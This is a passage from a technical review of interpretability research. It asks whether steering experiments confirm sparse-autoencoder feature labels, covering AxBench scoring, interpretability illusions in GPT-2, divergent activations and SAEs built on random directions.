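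The model behaved as if it had just read "primary" and was predicting what comes next. Later layers therefore treated the feature as a sign of that word, which matches the label. Even the moderate steering, which Arad and colleagues count as ineffective, changed the output from a woman in black clothes to a teacher, though one sample is weak evidence.

The few features with high input and output scores often promote a word that tends to follow the word that activates them. Steering with a "contact" feature in layer 18 made the model write "lenses" repeatedly, and steering with a "mission" feature made it write "statement". The labels correctly describe the input, but steering doesn't necessarily produce the same word.

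Arad and colleagues then returned to AxBench and discarded the features with low output scores. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features that scored at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546. With a threshold of 0.01 it rose only to 0.338.

Arad and colleagues' unfiltered score of 0.293 was well above the 0.191 that Wu and colleagues had reported. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may be responsible. They also used a different judging model, and they averaged each rating over the five answers before taking the harmonic mean, while Wu and colleagues scored each answer separately. Averaging first can never lower the result, and it can raise it. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, another gets the reverse, and both get 2 for fluency. Both answers get zero when scored separately, but averaging first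 gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2.

This objection does not affect the rise from 0.293 to 0.546, because the scoring was the same before and after, but it weakens the comparison with other methods. Arad and colleagues report that filtered SAE features beat every other method of steering by internal activations at layer 31, but they took the other methods' figures from Wu and colleagues. Discarding a feature also removes its concept from the test, while the other methods were tested on all 500 concepts.

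### The direct path to the next word

The output score never consults the label. It checks whether pushing a direction promotes the words that the direction favours, and in a late layer this can happen with hardly any help from the rest of the model. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector $c\,d_i$ added at one layer is still there at the end, along with whatever changes it caused in later layers. For a token $t$ whose row in $W_U$ is $u_t$, the logit changes by roughly

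$$\Delta z_t \approx \frac{c\,(u_t \cdot d_i)}{s} + (\text{changes made by later layers})$$

where $s$ is the scale that the final normalisation divides by. The first term is the direct path. It depends on the direction and the output matrix, and it would be there if no later layer responded to the feature at all.

Small changes in a logit matter a great deal. If the logit of a token with probability $p$ rises by $\delta$ and the others stay put, the new probability is

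$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\delta}}$$

Adding 2 to the logit of a token with a 1% probability raises that probability to about 7%. If each token is an independent draw, the chance that the word appears at least once in 25 tokens rises from 22% to 83%. Once "hair" appears, the model will usually keep writing about it, and a judge sees a fluent passage on the right subject and gives it full marks.

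Such a success supports the claim that the feature promotes the word. It gives little reason to think that the feature carries information about hair that the model could use for anything else. Adding the row of $W_U$ for "hair" could produce similar text without an SAE.

The direct path can still be part of how the model works. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a late feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. The feature is active where such words are likely to come next, and the text before those places has no simple description. "About to write a word like *reputation*" may be an accurate label for it. If the label were just "reputation", as a short summary would produce, a reader couldn't tell whether the feature concerns the subject of the text or the next word.

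Two checks would help separate the readings. The first is to subtract $c\,d_i$ from the final vector just before the model computes its logits, so that only the changes made by later layers remain. The second is to block every word on the feature's logit-lens list and see whether the text still shifts to the topic of hair. The code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet already has evidence of this second kind, since the corrected program output was not a word the label would suggest.

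The strength of the push also matters. Paulo and colleagues point out that a strong enough push makes any feature "trivially interpretable", because the model then produces nearly the same next-token scores whatever the prompt. They therefore compare features only at pushes that change the model's predictions by the same amount. In AxBench, as strength increased, the concept rating rose and then fell in the earlier layers. In the later layers it mostly kept rising, while the instruction rating dropped. The direct path would explain this, since a large push in a later layer has fewer remaining layers to disrupt.

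### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen found in May 2026 that labels based only on activations can predict steering well, which suggests that detection and effect are less separate than the output score implies. They took posts and their tags, such as "baseball", from eleven Stack Exchange forums. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active. They then treated the feature as a yes-or-no test for the tag, using whichever threshold on that share worked best. They scored the match with a version of F1, which combines the fraction of passing posts that have the tag with the fraction of tagged posts that pass, and adjusted it for how common each tag is.

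They kept tags with at least 50 posts, dropped features with an output score below 0.001, and took the 50 best matches from each forum. Then they clamped each feature in Gemma 2 9B and scored the answers on AxBench. On several forums, the features did about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, had done in the original benchmark. The features still scored below prompting overall, but most of that gap disappeared on the concept rating alone.

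Removing the output score from the pipeline made only a modest difference. Features chosen without it also steered better than randomly chosen ones when both kept their old Neuronpedia labels, so the improvement does not come only from simpler tags that are easier for a judge to recognise.

This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, who chose features for detection and gained nothing. The two searches favour different features, which may explain the conflicting results. Wu and colleagues used a feature's highest activation anywhere in a text, so a feature that responds to one telling word does well. Jørgensen and Hansen used the share of tokens on which a feature is active, which favours features that stay active throughout a post. A text about baseball usually stays about baseball, so for a feature of that kind "the text is about X" and "the next words will be about X" are nearly the same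 prediction, whereas after the word "primary" the two predictions differ.

### Whether success "would confirm" the label

Jørgensen and Hansen have a good but limited reason to say that successful steering "would confirm" a label. A label found in one collection of texts may be an accident of that collection, and steering tests the model without using those texts. But steering had already influenced some of their labels. On seven of the forums, at layer 32, they steered with the labels their method assigned, adjusted the method's settings to raise the concept rating, and repeated this a few times. They kept layer 17 and the other four forums out of this tuning, so the results there are a fairer test.

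Jørgensen and Hansen chose the steering strength separately for each pair of feature and label, from twenty values between 100 and 575. Wu and colleagues also chose a strength for every concept in AxBench, so this step cannot explain the better scores, although Jørgensen and Hansen present it as a departure from AxBench. Nor do the scores simply reflect lucky picks, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose the strength on fifteen answers and reported the score on five others, repeating this with different splits.

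Jørgensen and Hansen chose the strength that maximised a score that includes the concept rating, so the label being tested influences the strength at which it is tested. The claim under test therefore becomes that the output fits the label at some strength in the range. Suppose a feature brings up horses at a strength of 200 and cavalry at 400. With the label "cavalry", it would be tested at 400 and pass, but with the label "horses" it might be tested at 200 and pass just as easily. A fair test would also find the best strength for the rival label and compare the two scores, which Jørgensen and Hansen did not do.

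Their published examples show that the rivals are not imaginary. They list several as failures of the AxBench judge, which gave the concept zero although the output seemed close to the label:

- With the "cavalry" feature turned up, the model rewrote a sentence about a chicken that is ready to eat so that it also concerned a horse.
- With the "training" feature, it drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", which means the growth of muscle.
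- With the "Spain" feature, it wrote a comment in a piece of code in Spanish.

"Horses", "muscle growth" and "Spanish" would fit these outputs at least as well as the tags do, though the judge may also have been too strict. If steering reveals the true label, these outputs are reasons to change the labels, and blaming the judge instead protects the labels from the evidence meant to test them. The tags themselves may be at fault. "Cavalry" presumably came from a history forum, where most posts about horses could well be about cavalry, and no amount of matching within that forum would distinguish the two.

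The examples also provide evidence about the direct path. Steering with a "China" feature in layer 32 of the model's 42 produced a list of sights that included "The Temple of China's Heaven", where the word "China" seems forced in. A "poster" feature in the same layer produced a concert review full of "orchestral posters". By contrast, when steered with an "alcohol" feature in layer 17, the model still translated "good evening" into French correctly, then advised the user to drink responsibly. That advice takes more than a higher score for the word "alcohol". The difference between layers is not consistent, since steering with a "formula-1" feature in layer 32 made the model rewrite a pop song around pole positions and starting grids.

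The same method failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well. Jørgensen and Hansen do not conclude that the labels there were wrong, and they are probably right, because the SAE or the range of steering strengths could have caused the failure. But since steering can fail for so many reasons other than a wrong label, successful steering cannot prove that a label is correct.

### Labels written from effects

When the output suggests a better label than the activating texts did, one could simply write the label from the output. The case for this goes back to 2023, when Huang and colleagues tested labels that GPT-4 had written for single neurons in GPT-2 XL. Among 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 on the usual measure, only 64% of the phrases that fitted a label activated its neuron, and only half of the phrases that activated a neuron fitted its label.

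Huang and colleagues then ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4 had linked them to a concept, such as numbers or places, and replaced their activations with those from other inputs. On most tasks this changed the model's answers no more than doing the same to an equal number of random neurons. Neurons they picked by measuring activations on the relevant words had much larger effects. So the activations contained information about the neurons' effects that the written labels had lost. This agrees with what Jørgensen and Hansen later found for SAE features.

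Paulo and colleagues went on to write labels from steered text and to score them by their effects. A scoring model reads text that Gemma wrote with the feature turned up, and text that it wrote without. The score is the average rise in the log-probability that the scoring model gives to the label:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

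Features whose inputs were hard to describe had effects that were, if anything, slightly easier to describe. Each feature had two labels, one written from its inputs and one from its effects, so this weak negative correlation doesn't show that a good input label makes steering worse.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, put both kinds of label through the same tests. They wrote output labels in two ways, from the tokens that the logit lens favours and from the tokens whose logits rise or fall most when the feature is clamped. For the output test, a judge reads a label and three sets of text, one written with that feature turned up and two with random other features, and has to pick the right set. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. On SAEs for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right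 for:

- 49.2% of labels written from activating texts
- 54.9% of labels written from changes in the logits
- 56.5% of labels written from the logit lens

These figures overstate how well all three do, because some correct answers are guesses. If the judge recognises a fraction $k$ of the labels and guesses on the rest, it is right on $k + (1-k)/3$ of them. A score of 49.2% then means it recognised about 24%, and 56.5% means about 35%. On that assumption, slightly more than half of the passes by labels from activating texts were lucky guesses. A single pass is therefore weak support for a label, and it is weaker still because the wrong options came from random features rather than similar ones.

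This test also unfairly favours labels based on a feature's effects. A label written from the tokens that a feature promotes when clamped will probably fit text the model generates with that feature clamped, whatever normally activates it. Success shows that the labeller summarised the effect accurately, but it is not evidence that the feature detects the concept.

Only the other test checks whether a label describes what activates the feature. In it, a model writes some sentences that should activate the feature according to the label, and others that should not. Labels based on activating texts usually did better on this test, though on these SAEs a label that combined both kinds of output evidence trailed by only 3.5 points. Labels that combined input and output evidence did best overall. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on texts about competition in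 business and finance and makes the model write about war. Neither "business competition" nor "war" is wrong, but only together do they suggest trade wars and bidding wars.

They also compared the two labels by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they described different aspects that could combine, as with the war feature, and in another 23% the output label was a broader version of the input label. In the remaining 13% they had no clear relation. For example, one feature was labelled both as mentions of notable places, organisations or events and as self-reflection and purpose. At most one of these labels can fully describe the feature, but both had passed the tests.

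Some evidence suggests, however, that what a feature promotes is a guide to what activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that had never been active in Neuronpedia's data and tried to activate them with prompts based on their output labels and tokens. They succeeded with 62% of those in the residual stream, most often with a prompt that contained a single promoted token. But they tried about 1,600 prompts per feature and counted one activation as a success, so the result shows that a link exists, not that it is strong.

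### Interpretability and steering across whole dictionaries

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, asked whether dictionaries with more predictable features also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE they averaged how well a judge could predict activations from labels, and separately computed an AxBench steering score for 100 features. The rank correlation between the two averages, Kendall's $\tau$, was 0.298. Ignoring ties, $\tau$ is the share of pairs in which the two rankings agree minus the share in which they disagree, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also the better one for steering in about

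$$\frac{1 + 0.298}{2} \approx 65\%$$

of pairs. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs ($\tau = 0.54$) and disappeared among those with the most active features.

This result is about whole SAEs, so it doesn't show how much to trust the label on any one feature. An SAE design that produces clearer features might also produce stronger steering directions. That would create a positive correlation across SAEs even if, within each SAE, the features with the best labels steered no better than the rest.

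Wang and colleagues also selected features by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Like the output score, this measure doesn't depend on the label, but it also doesn't depend on which tokens become more likely. Selecting by it raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 for selection by output score. They report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but their averages for the three models imply improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. They also tried several subsets for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which favours the method somewhat. Even so, the result suggests that many of the features that fail on AxBench have little effect of any kind when amplified, and that fewer have effects contrary to their labels.

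Wang and colleagues report that the link between interpretability and steering disappears after this selection ($\tau = -0.069$). They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively. But this correlation uses the percentage by which selection improved each SAE, not its steering score after selection. Suppose that selection takes a highly interpretable SAE from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.25. The first steers better both before and after selection, but its gain is 100% and the second's is 150%. Interpretability could therefore have almost no correlation with the gain and still correlate positively with the final score.

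In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) give better evidence that activations can miss effective features. They studied methods that rank features by how differently they activate on examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, then steer with the top 100 together. When they replaced the lower half of that set with random picks from further down the ranking, some of the 32 resulting sets steered Gemma 2 2B better than the original. Liu and colleagues attribute this to features that have similar decoder directions but activate differently, so that some rank high and others low. Adding close neighbours of the top features, weighted by similarity, improved the average success rate of all four ranking methods tested, mostly by a few percentage points or less. Such neighbours can activate on different texts, and so get different labels,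 even though steering along any of their directions has much the same effect.

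## An intervention that works through a direction the model does not use

A direction can track a concept accurately, and changing it can alter the output just as the concept predicts, even though the model never uses that direction for the concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen. They studied swaps between real inputs, usually a gentler intervention than steering. If $h$ and $h'$ are a model's activations on two inputs, and $v$ is a direction of length one, a swap along $v$ gives

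$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (h' \cdot v - h \cdot v)\,v$$

The component along $v$ now comes from the second input, and everything orthogonal to $v$ stays the same. Both parts come from real inputs, but there may be no input that produces them together.

### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network small enough to work out by hand. It takes a number $x$, computes the hidden units $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs the third unit plus twice the second. The second unit is always zero, so the output is $x$, which comes from the third unit. The first unit also holds $x$ but does not affect the output.

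Suppose that the input is 1, and swap along $(1, 1, 0)$ using the value for an input of 5:

1. Scaled to length one, the direction is $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The component along it is $1/\sqrt{2}$ for the first input and $5/\sqrt{2}$ for the second.
2. The difference is $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the swap adds $(4/\sqrt{2})\,v = (2, 2, 0)$.
3. The hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$.
4. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

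The network now gives the answer for an input of 5, although the third unit still holds 1. The size of the change comes entirely from the first unit, because the second is zero for both inputs. But the swap writes the change equally into both units. The half in the first unit is lost, while the half in the second reaches the output with a weight of 2. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit disconnected and the second dormant. The swap works because it combines the information in one with the influence of the other, and neither is enough alone:

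| What takes its value from the input 5 | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units, each in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Component along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The exact answer depends on the weight of 2. With a weight of 1, the output would have been 3.

A label such as "the input" would pass two tests on this direction. The detection claim holds because the first two units sum to $x$ on every natural input, and the swap supports the output claim. Ablation would also mislead here. Removing the component along $(1, 1, 0)$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$ and an output of 0, which makes it look as if the network needs this direction to pass on its input. But setting the first two units to zero leaves the output at 1.

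### Names and landmarks in GPT-2

In a language model, this can happen in the MLP layers. An MLP expands the residual-stream vector into a larger set of hidden units, transforms each one, and uses a matrix to compress the result back to the original size. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the matrix reduces 3,072 hidden units to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activity, three quarters of the total, have no effect on anything later.

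Makelov and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, when a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and then "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 continues with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. The researchers trained a direction in that MLP so that swapping activations along it would reverse the position signal and make the model favour the wrong name. They did the same in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows the average percentage reduction in the correct name's logit lead, where 100% would remove the lead.

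| What they swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Every direction in the residual stream can be read by some later part of the model, so for the residual stream, "can read" refers to what the three main heads that copy names can read.

The MLP results match the toy network. Swapping the whole MLP activation doesn't reduce the correct name's lead over the wrong one, but swapping one direction within it does, mostly because of a component that has no effect by itself. The researchers also trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This reduced the lead even more, so the effect doesn't require anything the MLP learned.

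In a second experiment, on the larger GPT-2 XL, swapping activations along a trained direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, and swapping the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. This may explain an earlier finding that people can edit a fact in layers that do not appear to store it.

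### The reply: a second description of the same network

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They tested the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is genuine, by removing the unreadable part of its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$. The output depends only on the combination $(0, 2, 1)$, so the readable part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Swapping along that shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction would fail the test too.

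That figure depends on not rescaling the vector to length one. Rescaling improves the result here, although Wu, Geiger and colleagues write that rescaling would make it worse. The readable part becomes $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and the swap gives 5 again. But the readable part of $(1, 1, 0)$ becomes the same vector, so the suspicious direction also gives 5. Without rescaling, the suspicious direction gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine one. The test therefore still cannot separate the two directions in this network, as Wu, Geiger and colleagues conclude. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the readable part has 768 dimensions instead of one.

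They also argue that the suspicious direction belongs to a second correct description of the network. Twice the second unit equals the sum of the first two units plus their difference, so

$$y = (h_1 + h_2) + (h_2 - h_1) + h_3 = x - x + x$$

On this description, the network copies its input along two routes and cancels one copy. Replacing the first term with 5 gives $5 - 1 + 1 = 5$, and this effect is not illusory. Makelov and colleagues accept that the toy network can be described this way. They consider this unlikely for GPT-2, because similar directions should exist in every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, whatever the MLP's weights. It would be surprising if all of those MLPs contained meaningful signals that happened to cancel. Their argument assumes that an MLP is a natural unit of the model.

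Wu, Geiger and colleagues also criticise the experiments. The MLP swap made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a drop in a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a 50% reduction in its lead. GPT-2's average lead was much larger, at about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1. A 46.7% reduction would lower typical odds to about 6.5 to 1, a real effect even if it rarely changes the answer. Their criticism of the facts experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it only had to return one known answer and might not work for any other fact. In the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) report that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger is an author of both that version and the reply.

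The two sides disagree more about the word "illusion" than about GPT-2. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the names experiment, swaps in the residual stream changed the answer as intended in 70% of cases, compared with 4% for swaps in the MLP. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. The original paper shows that finding a direction that tracks a concept and produces the predicted output is not enough to show that the model uses it. The reply establishes that removing unreadable parts is not a general test of use, and that whether a model counts as using a direction can depend on how one divides the model into parts.

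### How far the problem reaches SAE features

SAE features are partly protected from this problem because SAE training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not a change to any particular answer. An SAE trained on the toy network's activations would receive only multiples of $(1, 0, 1)$. It would learn that direction, because mixing in the second unit would make its reconstructions worse. Steering along $(1, 0, 1)$ changes the output through the third unit, just as an ordinary input does.

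Most SAE steering also takes place in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions. A signal can bypass an MLP, as $x$ does by going through the third unit in the toy network, but at a given token no signal can bypass the residual stream. Steering there removes one way to be misled, but it doesn't guarantee that later layers will treat an artificial vector as they would a natural one.

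The SAE's protection also weakens as steering gets stronger. Suppose that a decoder direction has a component of 0.05 along a normally silent direction, and that the feature's activation reaches a maximum of 10 (invented figures). At that maximum, the feature adds 0.5 along the silent direction, which adds almost nothing to the SAE's reconstruction error. A later unit that responds only above 2 would stay off. At ten times the maximum, the setting used for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the feature adds 5 along the silent direction and the unit switches on.

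An SAE can also learn structure that is present in the activations but that the model ignores, a worry raised in the LessWrong forum discussion *activation space interpretability may be doomed*. If a feature consists entirely of ignored structure, steering with it has no effect, so the test catches it. A feature that is only partly ignored is harder to catch. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment, adding to each a random direction at right angles to it. With ten random directions per vector, the steering effect changed by only 0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations on average. If the original vectors had length one, as the random ones did, the combined vectors pointed 45 degrees away from them. Successful steering is therefore consistent with many directions other than the labeled one.

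Choosing features by their effects brings back some of the optimisation that SAE training leaves out. Suppose that a model uses 20 of the 16,384 features in a dictionary for refusal, and that half a percent of the others, about 82, can also produce refusals when clamped hard (these figures are also invented). The model would then not use about four in five of the features that pass a steering test for refusal. Testing the selected feature on new prompts would not solve this. Makelov and colleagues tested their name directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, and the effect remained. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes a statistical method, knockoffs, for limiting false discoveries among selected features. Such methods guard against chance associations, which do not include a feature that works reliably through a silent pathway. The matched random directions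 in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* might not expose such a feature either, because a random direction may miss the pathway.

### Activations that no text produces

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) extended the question from swaps to interventions in general. They compared natural activations with those produced by three common methods, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and found that all three moved activations away from the natural distribution. Clamping that adds the reconstruction error back avoids the divergence caused by imperfect reconstruction, but changing the feature's value can still cause divergence.

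Their main example is a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Class A inputs have the activations $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ or $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and class B inputs have $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ or $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. The network has three later units, and any activity in them means A. The third computes the first two numbers minus the last two, with negative results set to zero, so it is silent on all four natural inputs. The difference between the class averages gives the steering vector $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the first B input gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the third unit becomes

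$$0.5 + 0.5 - 1 + 0.5 = 0.5$$

The network answers A, as intended, but only through a unit that no natural input activates. The same vector also changes the answer for the second B input to A, this time through the first unit, which one of the natural A inputs activates. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell these two successes apart.

Some unnatural activations cause no problems. Swapping the third unit in the toy network produces $(1, 0, 5)$, which no input can produce, but the mismatch is in the first unit and has no effect. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless when it does not affect the claim being tested. They also show that an intervention can appear harmless in one context and change the answer in another, so finding no problem on a few prompts offers limited reassurance.

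They suggest checking which units an intervention activates. For a feature labelled "refusal", one could compare the later units active during steering with those active during ordinary refusals. They also tried training interventions to stay close to natural activations. On a seven-billion-parameter model, this reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy, but they warn that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

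Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved a broader result in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. Under their assumptions, the probability that any prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation is zero. Prompts form a countable set, while activations can vary continuously, so prompts can reach only isolated points in the space of activations. But the same reasoning applies to a push far too small to affect the output, so the theorem can't be used to distinguish a gentle intervention from a damaging one. Their experiments on three models are more useful for that. They searched for prompts that would reproduce the steered activations, including prompts with many examples, and the closest matches were still well away from the steered activations.

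When judging a label, how far steered activations are from natural ones matters more than whether any natural activation matches them exactly. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a model becomes less reliable as stronger steering pushes activations further from their usual region. The direction of steering also matters. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" to compare steering in a straight line with steering along a curve fitted to natural activations. Steering along the curve produced outputs closer to the model's ordinary ones. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) uses a generative model of activations to keep steered activations near natural ones. These methods could make a steering test fairer, since a label has weaker support if steering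 produces the expected effect only far from the natural region.

Models also seem to partly repair unnatural activations. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) followed artificial activations through the layers of several models with seven or eight billion parameters. Natural activations usually grow moderately in length from layer to layer. Artificial ones with similar statistics often shrank at first, then gradually came to behave like natural ones. The researchers describe the regions where natural activations lie as basins that attract nearby activations. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found separate basins for refusing and complying, and pushing a single token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request.

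This supports the assumption behind many steering tests, that later layers process a forced activation much as they process a natural one. But Finlayson and colleagues measured the shape of the activation space, which doesn't rule out that an activation could pass through an unusual pathway before it settles. Reaching the refusal basin also doesn't show what normally takes the model there, because a feature that plays no part in ordinary refusals could still push an activation across the boundary.

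## Feature dictionaries built on random directions

If an SAE's directions follow real structure in the model, an SAE that cannot learn its directions should perform much worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026) by fixing parts of an SAE at random values and training the rest. They report that these partly random SAEs match ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The editing score is the most relevant to steering because it measures the effect of changing a feature's activation.

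### Three partly random SAEs

The researchers built three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: every direction $d_i$ is a random vector that never changes. Training sets only the encoder.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights $w_i$ are random and never change. Training sets the activation threshold and the directions.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder trains freely.

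Most of the experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features per SAE. These are the results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, with an average of 160 active features per token:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
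| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The headline scores come from different baselines. The 0.69 for sparse probing is from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for causal editing is from the soft-frozen decoder. The 0.87 for interpretability is probably also from the soft-frozen decoder, which scores 0.88 in the detailed results. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder, the only baseline whose directions are entirely random, does nearly as well as the trained SAE on probing but far worse on editing.

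The interpretability score measures how often GPT-4o-mini can tell from a label which texts activate a feature, and guessing would score 0.5. A soft-frozen SAE learns its encoder freely, so it is not very surprising that its features have clear activating texts. The frozen encoder is a harder test. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, though even that is notable when the encoder weights are random. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead, and found that SAEs trained on it had about as many interpretable features as SAEs trained on a real model. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so those labels must describe patterns in the text.

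Sparse probing picks the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well that feature alone separates the two sets of texts. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any given concept by chance. With five features per concept, the trained SAE's lead grew, scoring 0.849 against 0.797 for the best baseline.

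### Moving Paris to Japan

The causal-editing test comes from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, a benchmark that includes 3,552 cities with six attributes: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. It asks whether an intervention can change one attribute and leave the others alone. To move Paris to Japan with an SAE:

1. Run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and record the feature activations at "Tokyo".
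2. Run it on "Paris is in the country of", and at "Paris" replace the activations of selected features with the values from Tokyo.
3. Decode the result, put it back into the model and check whether the answer is now Japan.
4. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak" and check that the answer is still French.

The share of successful changes is called Cause, and the share of other answers that stay the same is called Isolation. The final score is their average:

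$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

An intervention that changes nothing gets 0 for Cause and 1 for Isolation, so it scores 0.5. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above that and the frozen decoder 0.054 above it, about a quarter as much. Korznikov and colleagues also tested layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, where trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. Hardly any intervention worked at those two layers, so the similar scores show little. The evidence that a partly random SAE can edit as well as a trained one comes from one layer of one model.

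The frozen decoder's low score may partly reflect reconstruction error, rather than only its random directions. Step 3 feeds the model a reconstruction, and the frozen decoder's reconstruction explains only 57% of the variance.

The average also doesn't show how an SAE scored on Cause and Isolation separately. An average of 0.72 could mean 0.44 on Cause with a perfect Isolation score, or about 0.7 on both. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports both numbers for another SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for Isolation. Korznikov and colleagues report only the average, so their trained and soft-frozen SAEs may have similar averages but different Cause and Isolation scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the test five times on one unchanged SAE. The standard deviation was 0.001 for the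 average and 0.019 for Cause, so the balance between Cause and Isolation shifted from run to run while the average barely changed.

RAVEL swaps feature values between real inputs, which is gentler than hard clamping, but it doesn't use feature labels. Korznikov and colleagues used the *SAEBench* version (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which trains a mask to select the features to edit. A good score therefore shows that some group of features in the dictionary can change which country the model associates with a city, regardless of what the texts that activate those features have in common. Karvonen and colleagues add that changing a few key features can alter behaviour even when the concept is spread over many others.

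A poor Isolation score doesn't refute a label either. Huang and colleagues found country and language hard to separate with every supervised method they tried, so changing a feature correctly labelled "country" might well change the language too.

### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

A cosine of 0.8 with a random vector sounds close to random, but it leaves a good deal of room. At that limit, a direction of length one is

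$$d_i = 0.8\,r_i + 0.6\,u_i$$

where $r_i$ is the random starting direction and $u_i$ is a direction at right angles to it, which training can choose. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen direction can reach 0.6 with almost any target, some thirty times as much.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting vector being close enough to reach an arbitrary direction is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out a soft-frozen SAE containing the model's exact direction for a given concept, but the SAE could still contain many directions that partly align with it.

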